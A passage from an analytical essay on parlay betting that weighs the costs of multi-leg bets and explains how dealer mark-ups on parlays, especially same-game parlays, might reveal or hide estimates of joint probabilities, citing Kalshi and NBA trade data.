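If each leg has a 50% chance of winning and the bettor expects to gain 1% on it, a five-leg parlay raises the expected gain to about 5%, but the standard deviation of its payoff is nearly six times that of a single bet. The bettor would do better with a single bet, and better still with a two-leg parlay. Separate bets are best if each leg has less than about a one-in-three chance, and a five-leg parlay is best only if each leg has about a 70% chance. These thresholds hardly change with the size of the bettor's advantage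 or dislike of risk. Whelan argues that most legs people choose have a 50% chance or less, while the typical parlay has five legs.

Long (2026) reaches a different result by letting the bettor buy single bets and parlays together. If several games happen at once, a bettor who wants wealth to grow as fast as possible should also buy a parlay on every combination of the good bets, because a parlay puts the winnings from one game on the next. But the parlay stakes are tiny. With a 1% advantage on each of two even-odds games, the bettor should stake about 1% of their money on each game and about 0.01% on the parlay. Long's argument can justify buying some parlays, but not spending mostly on ten-leg parlays.

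Whelan's blog post *Why Bookmakers Love Multi-Leg Bets* suggests that parlays also appeal to buyers because those who lose often feel that they came close. With five even-odds legs, missing by exactly one leg is five times as likely as winning. The post also shows that a 5% bookmaker's margin on each leg compounds to an average loss of about 23% on a five-leg bet.

Someone with information about how events are related would naturally bet on a short parlay of those events and would have little use for a long parlay on separate games. On the first NFL weekend of the season, however, the median parlay on Kalshi had about six legs, and parlays with at least 11 legs accounted for 47% of volume.

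### Legs in the same game

A same-game parlay combines events from one game, such as a team winning and the teams together scoring more than 45 points. These events are often related. *Correlated parlay betting* (Davis, Dawson and Krieger, 2018) reports that college football games from 2005 to 2015 were more likely to have high total scores when the favorite beat the predicted margin.

Quantcha gives the example of the Seattle Seahawks at 70% to win and 70% to score more than 21.5 points. If the two events were independent, a parlay on both would be worth 49 cents, but a dealer might reasonably price it at 60. Read as a probability, that price implies that the Seahawks win about 86% of the time when they score more than 21.5 points.

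Because of the mark-up, a parlay price above the product of its leg prices isn't reliable evidence that the legs are positively correlated. If two legs each cost 50 cents, a parlay on independent events would be worth 25 cents, but a dealer might charge 30. In Moshrefi's data, 30-cent parlays with legs in different games won only 24% of the time.

A trader could measure the mark-up by asking for prices on all four combinations of two events. Suppose the dealer's estimates match the two-state example and the dealer adds six cents to each:

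| Result | Dealer's estimate | Price to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 0.42 | $0.48 |
| Only A | 0.08 | $0.14 |
| Only B | 0.08 | $0.14 |
| Neither | 0.42 | $0.48 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **$1.24** |

The four prices add up to $1.24, so the mark-ups total 24 cents. Taking six cents off each price recovers 0.42 for "both". If the dealer had instead raised every price by the same percentage, dividing by 1.24 would give 0.39. Either figure is far above 0.25, the probability if the events were independent, so the trader can detect a strong relationship without knowing exactly how the dealer sets the mark-up.

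For parlays with a No leg, *ParlayMarket* estimates the probability of "A and B" by subtracting the price of "A but not B" from the price of A. Any mark-up cancels if it is the same in both prices. But Moshrefi found that single-game prices were accurate and only parlays carried a mark-up. With the table's prices, the subtraction would then give 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.36 instead of 0.42.

Parlays with more legs leave more of the joint distribution undetermined. With three events, the leg prices and one parlay price supply only four of the seven numbers needed to specify it. Two-leg parlays are therefore the best place to look for joint information. Moshrefi and colleagues collected 29,781 same-game parlay trades from NBA games between April and June 2026, and 95.7% of them had two legs. They used the data to estimate what it would cost a market maker to offer parlays, and did not test whether the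 prices were good joint forecasts.

### Do dealers learn from the bets?

All dealers see each request, but each learns only how the trader responded to its own quote. If traders with information about how two events are related kept accepting one dealer's price on the pair, that dealer could infer that the price was too low and raise it. The market maker in ParlayMarket's simulations learned correlations this way.

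To test the design on real bets, the researchers replayed 5,436 parlay trades from six NBA games on March 7, 2026. Their model started with no correlations and learned from each trade. In 73% of the trades, it would have matched or beaten the price the buyer paid. Selling only those parlays would have earned about $114,000, compared with $244,000 for selling all 5,436 at the actual prices. The model had a better ratio of profit to risk, but that comparison uses only five hourly returns from one evening. Since the buyers were paying a mark-up, even a model with mediocre estimates of joint probabilities could have made money.

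The mark-up also keeps some information out of prices. Suppose a dealer thinks a parlay has a 38% chance and sells it for 44 cents, while a trader knows the chance is 42%. Buying at 44 cents would lose the trader money on average, so the trader doesn't buy, and the dealer's mistake stays in the price.

Some bettors do appear to have joint information. When Kalshi began charging dealers a fee on parlays in August 2026, it exempted NFL parlays with uncorrelated legs. Tupikova sees correlation as the main risk in pricing parlays, because it is hard to estimate and well-informed bettors can exploit dealers' mistakes. That risk would be smaller if bettors never knew more about correlations than dealers did.

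### What the mark-up may hide

Dealers may have very good estimates of joint probabilities that they never publish. Whelan notes that sportsbooks usually price same-game parlays by Monte Carlo simulation, which plays out a game thousands of times on a computer. The parlay's probability is the share of simulated games in which every leg happens. This method can handle relationships among three or more events, which the pairwise formula in ParlayMarket can't. Kalshi's dealers probably use similar models, and they lose money if their correlations are wrong.

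In that case, parlay prices would contain information about joint probabilities even if no buyer had any. Cross-game parlays could help uncover it. Suppose a dealer charges 52 cents for a parlay of two 70-cent legs from different games and 63 cents for one with two 70-cent legs from the same game. The first price is three cents above 49 cents, the product of the leg prices. If the second price includes the same mark-up, the dealer estimates a 60% chance that both same-game legs win.

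The mark-up is probably higher on single-game parlays than on cross-game ones, because correlated legs are riskier to price. Sports Illustrated reports that traditional sportsbooks can keep well over 20% of stakes on live and single-game parlays. If so, applying the cross-game mark-up to single-game parlays would overstate the correlation between legs.

Good estimates from dealers' models would also have to pass the added-information test. That may be hard, because simulations draw largely on past games, which anyone can study. The NBA trades that Moshrefi and colleagues collected would suit a first test, since nearly all have two legs and the games are over.

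Quantcha proposes that exchanges publish dealers' quotes after a delay and without names. Researchers would then see both bids and offers, including quotes that buyers turned down. The midpoint between a dealer's bid and offer should be closer to the dealer's actual estimate than the price a buyer paid is.
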